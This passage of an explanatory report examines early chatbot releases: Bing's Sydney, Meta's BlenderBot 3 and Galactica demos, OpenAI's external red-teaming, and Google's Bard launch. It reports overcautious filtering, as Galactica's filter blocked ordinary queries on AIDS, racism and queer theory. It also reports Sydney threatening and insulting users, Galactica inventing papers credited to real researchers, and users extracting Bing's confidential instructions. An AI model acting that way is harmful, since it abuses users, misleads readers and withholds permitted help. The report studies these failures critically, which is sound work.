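This account fits Roose's conversation, which was long and personal, but it fits the others less well. O'Brien got hostile replies within a few questions. Von Hagen's message, in Willison's version, reads like the start of a chat, and the bot made its threat in the reply. Curious_Evolver argued for a while, but mostly mildly, and at one point assured the bot of good intentions. A model that merely copied the user's manner would have been unlikely to answer that its user had been "wrong, confused, and rude".

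Mehdi told NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million testers. But the examples he could point to were the ones that users had chosen to publish, and most people do not publish their chats. Even rare conditions add up at that scale. Microsoft had put the share of conversations with 50 or more messages at about 1 percent. If each of a million testers had held just one conversation, there would have been about

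0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

such long chats. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many of them went wrong.

The company's other reassuring figure, that 71 percent of ratings on AI-powered answers were a thumbs up, also provides little information about the quarrels, because it combines ratings of exchanges as different as recipe requests and accusations of murder. It also includes only users who chose to rate an answer.

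### Instructions, training and web search

Others looked for a cause in the hidden instructions. In the leaked text, Microsoft told the model that its replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and Willison joked that it was managing that. Edwards thought another instruction, that the model's reasoning should be "rigorous, intelligent, and defensible", could encourage confrontation. A model that follows this instruction may defend a wrong answer instead of conceding. The instructions also described the rules as "confidential and permanent", and the bot used the same words when it scolded von Hagen.

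It is uncertain how reliable the leaked text is. A Microsoft spokeswoman confirmed that the list Liu revealed was "part of an evolving list of controls". But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* argued that the leaks left out major parts of the real instructions and that the model had probably invented other parts. Other commenters replied that they had repeatedly extracted the same text. The instructions called for uncontroversial replies, so they cannot alone explain the hostility.

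A second theory is that the misbehavior came from how Microsoft trained the model. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. ChatGPT made factual errors too, but rarely insulted anyone. Willison guessed that Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on written instructions to control a newer model. The LessWrong commenter similarly proposed that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had trained in a hurry on sample dialogues.

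This turned out to be partly right. O'Brien had said the new Bing ran on GPT-3.5, the family behind ChatGPT, but by April Microsoft had confirmed that it ran on GPT-4, among other systems. That also weakens Narayanan's complaint that Microsoft had "decided to remove" ChatGPT's guardrails, because guardrails that come from training are part of the trained model, and a company that switches to a different model has to build them again. The commenter also considered the lack of human feedback in training confirmed, but cited only a news report that OpenAI had urged more training, which does not show which methods Microsoft had used.

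Web search is the third candidate, and it best explains why the bot was so hostile to certain people. When von Hagen gave his name, the search results passed to the model led to his posts about the leaked rules. When a user asked about the bot's mistakes, it could find articles that described it as a liar or a failure. The model then had to continue a conversation between a chatbot called Sydney and somebody who had apparently exposed it, and in fiction such scenes usually turn hostile. Each new article about an angry Sydney gave the model more such material to find.

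Testers could not have used those articles before the launch, because they did not exist yet, but they could have written a fake one, asked the bot to read it and watched what happened. Search results about the preview also cannot explain the abuse that Gupta described in November 2022, before there was any such coverage. It seems most likely that the model already tended to argue with people who contradicted it, and that bad press and long chats made this worse.

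### OpenAI's reported warning

In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of too early a release of a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft went ahead despite hearing that it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange responses, according to IANS's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023). A LessWrong commenter quoted a passage from the Journal's article that dates the warning to early 2023 and adds that OpenAI wanted to train the technology more first.

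If the report is accurate, the warning is important because OpenAI knew the model better than anyone. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest. The same report described tension over the two launches, and Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing. "Strange" also does not necessarily mean abusive. Parakhin, the Bing executive, called the trouble "a genuine surprise", and he may have been sincere if he took OpenAI's advice as a general caution about an unfinished model. Even so, according to the report, Microsoft had been told that the model needed more work.

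### The limits on chats

On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day. After the fifth turn they had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the text the model received. Microsoft also seems to have barred the bot from discussing itself that day, as Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* noted. The bot began answering many questions by saying that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

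Many users wanted longer chats back. The following week, the Bing team raised the limits slightly and announced a choice of precise, balanced or creative answers (Microsoft, *The new Bing and Edge*). The later figures below come from Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

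| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | no limit | no limit |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

A cap of five turns would have ended Roose's conversation after a few minutes and Curious_Evolver's before the worst of the quarrel. It would not have stopped von Hagen, who needed only one message. The ban on discussing Bing itself was more relevant to his case and to O'Brien's, though it also blocked reasonable questions about the product.

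### Did the preview work as a test?

The preview exposed serious faults within a week, and Microsoft acted on them two days after its first public explanation. Microsoft said it was also adding problems from the preview to its automated tests, so that later versions would be checked for them before release. In these tests, one program simulates a user talking to Bing, and GPT-4 then labels the harmful conversations according to guidelines adapted from those of human experts.

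However, users had encountered the bot's abusive behavior before the February preview. Gupta reported it in November. A second user in the same forum thread, who had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, posted a reply in which the bot contrasted its own virtues with the user's faults and ended "You are human, and I am bot". The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* quoted the passage, which has nearly the same form as the February reply about a bad user and a good chatbot.

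The preview mostly added detail. It showed that the behavior extended beyond one or two people in India, that articles about the bot could trigger it, and that users could extract the bot's instructions. A few hundred testers might have established most of this, particularly if Microsoft had asked some of them to argue with the bot. Narayanan accepted that a company cannot anticipate every interaction without losing ground to its competitors, but did not think this was a responsible way to release a product to so many people.

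The preview was also poorly suited to showing whether the fixes worked. Microsoft shortened the chats and restricted their subject matter on the same day, and it was changing the product daily, so a drop in complaints could have had any of several causes. Mehdi cited steady engineering progress as the reason for raising the limit to 10 turns. By the end of March, Microsoft allowed 20, more than the 15 at which it had said the trouble began. On May 4, it opened the preview to everyone without a waitlist, calling the real-world testing "critical to our success". It did not publish how often the bot abused users before or after the changes.

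## Meta's public demos of BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, 2022

Six months before Microsoft opened its Bing preview, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website. The bot repeated antisemitic stereotypes within days, but Meta kept it online and published figures on how often users flagged its replies as rude. In November 2022 Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model that wrote scientific text. Scientists found that it made up papers and credited some of them to real researchers, and Meta took the demo down on its third day.

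### BlenderBot 3, a demo built to collect failures

Meta announced BlenderBot 3 on August 5, 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains why the developers wanted the public to use the chatbot. Researchers usually paid people to hold practice conversations with a chatbot, but they could not collect enough of these, and paid workers tend to talk about whatever their instructions suggest. Members of the public would bring their own subjects. The developers planned to retrain the model on the public's conversations and complaints and share the data with other researchers. They also thought that real conversations with people were perhaps the best test of a chatbot's safety.

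Meta built the largest version of BlenderBot 3, which had 175 billion weights, on OPT-175B, a language model it had already made available to researchers. For each message, the bot first decided whether to search the web and whether to consult its stored notes about the user. If it searched, it wrote a query, picked a passage from the results and based its reply on that passage.

A second program and a keyword list screened each reply before the user saw it. If either flagged the reply, the bot changed the subject. It did the same when the user's message looked unsafe, and it had prepared answers for topics such as self-harm and covid.

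Only adults in the United States could take part. Before chatting, they had to acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment and could make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to agree to report such statements and "not to intentionally trigger the bot" to make them, according to the wording Input published. The team had a good reason for this last promise, since deliberate abuse would contaminate the data it wanted for training. But the promise conflicted with the purpose of the demo, because users who kept it would not look for the failures that less scrupulous users were bound to cause.

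Users could click on a reply to see the search query and the passage behind it, and they could untick a box to keep their conversation out of the research data. They could also mark any reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they were given a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The bot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Gupta, by contrast, complained about Sydney on a general support forum.

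### The replies that made the news

Over the first weekend, Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, posted screenshots of his conversations with the bot. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that it told him Donald Trump was still president and Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". In a tweet listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 278*, Horwitz also complained that the bot kept trying to bring up the Indian leader Narendra Modi. The bot told another outlet that Jews "certainly are" too influential, according to Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation*.

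Other replies were merely odd, such as the bot's claims to be a Christian and a plumber. Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that it also called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "a good businessman" in one conversation and "too creepy and manipulative" in another. In *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, Gary Marcus, the critic who later wrote about Gupta's thread, advised people not to take such systems seriously.

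BlenderBot 3 probably did not pick up its prejudices from other people's chats, although the Popular Science headline implied that it had learned them from users. Meta had advertised a chatbot that improved through conversation, but Shuster and colleagues explained that the model did not learn while it was talking. They intended to retrain it later, in large batches, after filtering out users who seemed malicious. The antisemitic replies must therefore have come from the model's training, from web pages it found, or from what the same user had said earlier. Training is a plausible source, since Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, suspected that OPT-175B had learned discriminatory associations from Reddit discussions, one of its main sources of text.

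The BlenderBot team had reason to expect offensive replies. Before the launch, it had tested the model without its filters, using three automatic tools to detect unsafe language. At least one tool flagged 1.1 percent of the replies to harmless messages and 27.8 percent of the replies to hostile messages written to provoke the bot. The filters would have stopped some of those replies in the live demo, but the technical report included examples of conversations that had got past them.

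### How often users flagged the bot

Before it announced the bot, Meta had brought a first group of users to the site with a small advertising campaign. They flagged 0.16 percent of the largest version's 9,197 messages, or about 15, as rude or inappropriate, according to the technical report. Meta repeated the percentage in its press announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), but left out the total number of messages.

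Joelle Pineau, who directed fundamental AI research at Meta, provided better figures on August 8, in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). The demo had collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, which is

0.0011 × 260,000 = 286

messages. They had flagged another 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off topic.

Only a quarter of participants had given any feedback. Pineau did not make clear whether the 260,000 messages include those sent to participants who gave none. If they do, users had not judged many of the messages, and the true share of rude ones was probably higher. Flags also depend on the user's opinions, since someone who agreed with an antisemitic remark would have had no reason to report it.

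The same post contained a more basic error. It stated that 1.1 percent of *users* had flagged replies as incorrect or nonsensical, whereas in the technical report the figure was 1.1 percent of *messages*. The difference is large. If each message had a 1.1 percent chance of drawing such a flag, independently of the others, then the share of users who flagged at least one of 20 messages would be

1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 0.20

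or about one user in five.

The team checked whether users' flags were sensible by asking paid reviewers to judge a sample of messages from a smaller version of the bot. The reviewers agreed with 79 percent of the users' dislikes. Users in the sample were far ruder than the bot. The reviewers considered 31 percent of the users' messages bad, and 42 percent of the bad ones rude or inappropriate.

Meta kept the demo running. Pineau called the offensive replies "painful" but argued that companies needed public demos to make chatbots good enough for real products. Meyer noted how much had changed since Microsoft hurriedly withdrew Tay, and thought Meta's position was fair. He mainly objected that a demo open only to Americans would produce a chatbot with an American outlook.

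The demo produced the promised data. Xu, Ju and colleagues used it to train an updated model, BlenderBot 3x, described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They also released more than six million messages with identifying details removed. To their knowledge, no comparable collection was available to other researchers. Microsoft published no similar data from the Bing preview.

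### How Galactica worked

Galactica came from Papers with Code, a team at Meta AI that also ran a website linking research papers to their software. The team trained it on 106 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. About 83 percent came from 48 million scientific papers, and the rest included computer code, encyclopedias, textbooks, and databases of chemical compounds and proteins. The team hoped that a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts would produce a better model than the many web pages other developers used. They trained five versions of the model, with between 125 million and 120 billion weights.

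The software also split numbers into single digits and chemical formulas into single characters, and placed markers around each formula so that the model could distinguish it from ordinary prose.

In the training papers, the team replaced each reference with the cited paper's title and an author's name between markers. When Galactica reached a point in an article where a scientist would normally cite something, it produced the opening marker and then predicted a title and a name. It predicted them like any other words, without looking up either one in a catalog.

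The team had also tried giving each paper a code made of letters and digits. Titles led to more accurate citations overall, but the smaller models were more likely to make titles up. The team chose titles, so a wrong citation could still look right, with a believable title followed by the name of someone who worked in the field. Software could have caught a made-up code because it would have matched no paper.

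### What the paper measured

Galactica did well on many of the tests in its paper. The largest model correctly wrote 68.2 percent of 434 well-known equations when given their names, compared with 49 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3. The team tested citations by asking Galactica to name the paper that had introduced a given concept or to fill in a reference missing from a real paper, and compared the results with those of several search programs.

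| Citation test | Items | Largest Galactica model | Best search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from machine learning | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| References missing from real papers | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Taylor and colleagues presented these results as evidence that language models could become a valuable tool for exploring the literature. Galactica beat the search programs by a wide margin, but it failed to name the expected paper in 31 to 63 percent of cases. Its wrong answers, unlike those of a search program, could be papers that did not exist, though some would have been real and a few might have been suitable.

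Errors add up over a whole article. If each reference is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that five references are all right is

p⁵

which is about 16 percent at the best accuracy in the table and less than 1 percent at the worst. An article with five references would usually contain at least one that the user had to correct.

The team also tested Galactica with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health and law. The largest model chose the true answer 26 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for OPT-175B. The team called this performance low and concluded that carefully selecting the training text was not enough to make a model truthful.

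Galactica also showed less bias than rival models on most measures. In one test, researchers give a model pairs of sentences and record how often it rates the more stereotyped one as more likely, so an unbiased model would score 50 percent. Galactica scored 60.5, GPT-3 67.2 and OPT-175B 69.5. But Galactica did worse than GPT-3 on age and sexual orientation.

The paper's main tests did not measure how often Galactica's complete articles were true, although visitors to the website could request such articles. Taylor and colleagues wrote that language models needed a way to verify their output before companies built products on them, and that Galactica's tendency to cite popular papers probably needed correcting too.

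### How Meta advertised it

The Galactica demo opened on November 15, 2022. Visitors could request literature reviews, encyclopedia articles, lecture notes and answers to questions. The website called the model "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that a user could type some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

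Meta also warned, in a document accompanying the model, that it was "often prone to hallucination", the field's term for made-up content presented as fact, and that its output was not guaranteed to be truthful. The website displayed warnings too, including one beside each generated text, according to ZEE5's *Meta trained an AI on over 48 million science papers*.

Visitors therefore received conflicting messages. Carl Bergstrom, a biology professor, thought the real problem was that Meta had presented Galactica as a place to get facts. In a CNET article that World Culture Pictorial reposted, he compared it to "a fancy version of the game" in which a phone's autocomplete finishes a sentence. A warning about errors is of little help to students who don't yet know the subject well enough to recognize them.

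### What scientists found

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. He wrote on Twitter that in every case it was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He feared "an era of deep scientific fakes". Some of the texts Galactica generated cited nonexistent papers and software attributed to real authors, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*.

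Other users got Galactica to write absurd articles. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes*, by the statistician Gelman (2022), quotes an MIT Technology Review article pointing out that Galactica wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. Readers would recognize the bear article as false, but small mistakes such as wrong dates were more worrying because only a specialist would notice them.

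Some of Galactica's text was offensive or dangerous. Ars Technica described an encyclopedia entry about an imaginary research paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and noted that racist prompts produced text that sounded just as authoritative. LeCun later said that people had also asked for the benefits of antisemitism.

Meta's filter blocked legitimate requests, including one about AIDS, which has a vast scientific literature. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned no results. For the last two, Galactica displayed "Sorry, your query didn't pass our content filters" with a reminder that it was a scientific model, as Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reported. The filter seems to have reacted to sensitive words in the request rather than the claims in the resulting text, so it could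 block an article on the history of racism and allow one in favor of eating glass.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for better filters and suggested that Meta check for such hazards before a release. He added that Meta's AI division had no safety team, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022). The developers' safety tests, reported in the paper, covered stereotypes and toxic language, but they would not have revealed that the filter rejected queries about AIDS or that the model would recommend eating glass.

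Some results were good. One of Gelman's readers asked Galactica for an encyclopedia article on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, and posted the unedited output. The article is clear and mostly accurate, but its subject is a standard topic in machine learning, a field well represented in the training papers. Critics had little reason to publish results like this, so the texts that circulated do not show how often Galactica was wrong.

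### Why the demo ended

Meta took the demo offline early on Thursday, November 17. Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and announced that it had "paused the demo for now", without giving a reason. LeCun complained on Twitter that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", and added, "Happy?" *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) presumed that Meta planned to bring back an improved version, but a year later the press still described the demo as having lasted three days.

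LeCun explained the decision about a week later in a comment on Gelman's blog. He wrote that the developers had been "so distraught by the reaction" that they took the demo down themselves, without instructions from management or the public relations staff. Pineau gave a different reason in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), saying that Meta had withdrawn the demo so that people would not be misled into using it. Both accounts could be true, but they differ on whether the problem was the critics, as LeCun's implies, or the demo, as Pineau's does.

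LeCun defended Galactica as a research project, not a product. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he compared it to a driving assistant in a car. On Gelman's blog, he compared it to a keyboard that predicts what a scientist will type next. He argued that asking it about the benefits of antisemitism and then objecting to the answer was like wanting to ban kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. He also complained that most critics had never tried the model and that some had accused his colleagues of bad intentions.

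Gelman accepted that some of the reaction was unfair, but pointed out that LeCun had contradicted himself. LeCun had written that the demo was online so people could "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback". If so, the prompts about antisemitism and crushed glass were legitimate tests, and he could not also call them misuse. His comparison with a keyboard was also hard to reconcile with his announcement that Galactica would generate a paper. The comparison may fairly describe how the developers wanted scientists to use the model, but Meta had not advertised it that way.

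Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, sought a middle position in *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. He admired the technical work and saw exciting uses for it, but also a risk of large-scale fakery. He would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo, but admitted that nobody yet had a reliable way to weigh such a model's benefits against its harms.

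### What stayed available

Researchers could still get the model itself. On November 19, a member of the Lean community (2022), a group of mathematicians and programmers who use proof-checking software, noted that the demo was gone but the models were still online. Papers with Code's software page, *API for the GALACTICA model*, lists all five sizes. The team had kept the largest one small enough to run on a single server with high-end chips.

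The withdrawal therefore mainly protected casual users, such as a curious student who might have typed a question into the website and mistaken the answer for fact. It did little to stop people from mass-producing fake papers, the danger that worried Black and Ng, because anyone with some technical skill and a suitable computer could still run the models. Gelman wondered what it meant to pause a demo while leaving the models available. The pause made sense if Meta was mainly worried about casual users, as Pineau later suggested.

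### Meta's later reflections

Two weeks after Meta withdrew the Galactica demo, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also made things up and became enormously popular. A year later, Pineau thought Galactica had surprised people with hallucinations that would hardly be news in 2023. She maintained that Galactica made up less than other models because its developers had trained it on scientific writing. The Galactica paper offers only modest support for this. Galactica scored 26 percent on TruthfulQA, slightly better than the comparison model's 21 percent, and the test does not cover invented references.

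Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" people's expectations, and that the gap between those expectations and the state of the research was too big. She described the release as low-key, with a page on GitHub and a researcher's tweet, and said users had suddenly treated Galactica as a product for writing their papers. But Meta had given them that idea, through a public website that offered to write articles and a tweet from its chief AI scientist. Pineau also said Meta had not published a responsible-use guide with Galactica, and had since learned to do so. If she were releasing it again, she said, she would "just manage the release".

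In February 2023, Meta made researchers fill out a form to get its next major language model, Llama. LeCun blamed the reception of Galactica, saying that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone. But before Galactica, Meta had already limited OPT-175B and the largest BlenderBot 3 to researchers who applied, because it expected larger models to be easier to misuse. With Llama, it returned to that practice after making an exception for Galactica. Somebody leaked Llama's weights within about a week.

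### The two demos compared

| | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Collect conversations and complaints to improve chatbots | Help scientists find, combine and write up knowledge |
| Expected use | Conversation, for research and entertainment | Scientific articles, reviews, notes and answers |
| Warning | Users had to accept it before chatting | Displayed on the site and in the model's documentation |
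| Who could try it | Adults in the United States | The public |
| Where complaints went | Buttons and a menu beside each reply | Mostly Twitter |
| Largest model | On application | Free to download |
| Outcome | Demo continued, and Meta released the data | Demo ended on the third day, but the models stayed online |

The difference in purpose probably mattered most. Meta had asked for examples of BlenderBot's failures, so offensive replies, though unpleasant, served the demo's purpose. LeCun claimed a similar purpose for Galactica, but only after the criticism had begun. Meta had invited people to use Galactica for scientific writing, so when it made up a reference, it failed at its advertised task.

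The potential harm also differed. A user loses nothing when a chatbot claims to be a plumber, but a false statement in a generated scientific article can mislead people who read a copy without the website's warnings.

The feedback channels affected what Meta could learn. For BlenderBot, the team had each complaint with its conversation and search query, plus the total number of messages, so it could calculate a complaint rate. The public complaints about Galactica were mostly screenshots chosen by critics, and Meta did not publish how many texts the model had written or how many contained errors. Microsoft also gave no rate for the bad Bing chats.

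The demos differed in more than BlenderBot's consent page and thumbs-down button, so those features may not explain why it stayed online, and adding them might not have saved Galactica. Different teams ran the demos, and LeCun said the Galactica developers withdrew theirs because they were upset. Critics faulted BlenderBot mainly for offensive remarks, which Meta could promise to filter, while Galactica's critics objected to its central idea, that a language model could be a source of scientific knowledge without checking anything.

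### Did anyone rely on a Galactica text?

Critics mostly described harms that had not yet happened. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, warned of mass-produced fake papers and more work for the reviewers who would have to catch them. Gizmodo raised concerns about the reputations of scientists whose names appeared on work they had not done. The news reports and Meta's accounts do not identify a reader who believed a false Galactica text and acted on it, a journal that printed one, or a scientist whose reputation suffered because of one.

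Two public records nevertheless treat the harm as real. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 399* lists minority groups among the harmed parties. The OECD's *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022), a machine-written entry, concluded that the outputs had directly led to harm, such as the spread of misinformation. But the false texts known to have spread did so largely because critics posted them as examples of errors, so most people who read them also read that they were false.

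The blocked queries are a better example of harm that had already happened. A researcher who wanted an article on queer theory or AIDS could not get one from the demo, while people with other interests could. The harm was small, since the demo lasted less than three days and other sources were easy to find, but it did not depend on anyone believing a false statement.

The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none. A student who copied a made-up reference into an essay might never have discovered that it was fake, and would have had no reason to announce the mistake. Meta could have looked for such cases by asking users what they had done with the texts, but it has published no such findings.

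Galactica's developers are the only people known to have relied on it for a scientific publication. Taylor and colleagues disclosed that they had used it to help write their paper, including the abstract and conclusion, and to recommend citations they had missed. This was close to the use LeCun described, since they were experts who knew the literature well enough to reject a bad suggestion.

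## Trusted-tester programs at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Anyone could try Galactica, so critics could see what it got wrong. When a company gives a chatbot only to testers it has chosen, their complaints go to the company, which largely decides what the public hears. Google had about 10,000 outside testers try its chatbot Bard in early 2023, but the error that made headlines appeared in Google's own advertisement. OpenAI hired more than 50 experts to examine GPT-4 and published a long account of the risks they found, though some of the experts thought the testing should have gone further. By 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was restricting one of its models to selected organizations and had no plan to release it generally.

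### How a program works

OpenAI has described its procedure in the most detail. It has used outside testers since 2022, when it was preparing the image generator DALL-E 2. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, divide the work into four steps: choosing the testers, choosing the version of the model they will use, giving them instructions and a way to record results, and turning those results into repeatable tests.

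OpenAI staff usually pick the first topics to test, because they have seen the early test results, and then recruit people who know those topics. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3 they focused more on misleading images and bias. OpenAI later set up a standing network of testers so that it would not have to recruit afresh for each model (OpenAI, 2023). It wanted testers with expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but did not require experience with AI. Members might work as little as five hours a year.

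The version matters because each one can reveal different faults, as Ahmad and colleagues explain:

| What testers receive | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model is capable of | How the finished product will behave |
| Early model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses harmful requests | How the finished product will behave |
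| Nearly finished system | Whether the filters around the model work | How the company catches and bans abusive users |
| Released product | What users actually experience | Nothing in the product, but users already have it |

Testers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work in academic publications only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. An unreleased model's outputs and anything a tester discovers by using it are confidential. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the results. Several assessors have published reports under these terms, including the research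 groups METR and Apollo Research.

The company may give testers open-ended instructions, when it is looking for risks it has not thought of, or ask them to test for particular dangers. Testers record what they asked, what the model replied, the type of problem and how serious they think it is. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney had none of this structure, and it reached a support worker who did not know what Sydney was.

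After receiving the reports, staff check whether an existing policy covers each reply and, if so, whether the reply breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added safeguards and an automated test that detects when the model departs from the approved voices.

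Testers have no vote on the release. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and companies may disagree about what is safe, and call for thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold companies accountable for the risks that testing uncovers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of industry cases and research, found that red-teaming exercises often had a vague purpose and that what companies reported, disclosed and fixed varied from one exercise to another.

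### From AI Test Kitchen to Bard

Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT appeared, but gave outsiders only limited access to it. On August 25, 2022, it began letting small groups of Americans use an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Google (2022) extended the app to New Zealand later that year, telling users there that the demos "aren't finished products". One demo described imaginary places and another broke a goal into smaller tasks. In the third, LaMDA was meant to talk only about dogs, so that users could try to lead it off the subject. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

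Google said expert testers had found that LaMDA gave harmful replies that were easy to overlook, including stereotypes based on gender or culture. The model also sometimes failed to answer harmless messages because it could not distinguish them from hostile ones. Filters had reduced these risks but had not removed them.

The narrow demos protected users but limited what Google could learn. A conversation about dogs is unlikely to lead to an argument about what year it is, like the one that occurred on Bing. Google also couldn't use the app to learn what people would ask a chatbot that answered questions on any subject.

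ChatGPT's success changed Google's plans. On February 6, 2023, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, introduced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). Bard was an "experimental conversational AI service" that drew on the web and could discuss almost anything. Pichai opened it to trusted testers that day and promised a wider release within weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback.

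Prakash (2023) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that about 80,000 Google employees and 10,000 trusted testers had tried Bard by its wider release on March 21. In the passages Prakash quoted from his staff memo, Pichai gave the number of outside testers and said they came from varied backgrounds, but did not mention what they found.

### The telescope in the advertisement

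Pichai's announcement came with a short animation in which a user asked Bard what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope might interest a nine-year-old. Bard's answers included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, about 17 years before James Webb launched.

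Reuters pointed out the mistake on February 8, just before a Google event in Paris to show off Bard. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 percent that day and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*. Bove (2023), in *A robot’s $100 billion error*, put the share price at about $99 around midday, down from $108 the evening before.

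The mistake probably doesn't explain the whole fall. RTÉ also blamed the Paris event, at which Google did not explain how or when it would build Bard into its search engine. Microsoft had presented the new Bing a day earlier, and investors were already worried that Google was falling behind. The $100 billion loss therefore reflects Google's competitive position more than any harm from the astronomy error.

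If a tester had reported the same mistake to Google, the company could have corrected it quietly. But the advertisement was public and had more than a million views on Twitter by the next day, and anyone could check the answer without access to Bard. Google had also chosen the example itself, so it could not blame a hostile user or an unusually long conversation, as Microsoft did a week later. People could reasonably assume that Bard's other answers were no better than the one Google had picked to advertise it.

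A Google spokesperson told Bove that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. This was an odd defense, since Google had released the advertisement on the day the program opened and one employee could have caught the mistake with a web search.

### The warnings Google kept inside

In April 2023, Bloomberg made more serious complaints public in an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google employees. Insurance Journal carried the investigation as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). One employee who had tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving could get someone killed. In February, an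 employee had written "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed.

Bad advice about flying or diving is more dangerous than a mistake about an exoplanet. Staff made these complaints in internal messages, so they did no public damage at the time. It is less clear what the 10,000 outside testers told Google.

Members of Google's AI governance team also submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled it. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

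Google had by then relaxed its standards for products. Gennai had told her team in December that a score of 80 or 85 percent for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch, though engineers still needed 100 percent for child safety. Some employees said that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

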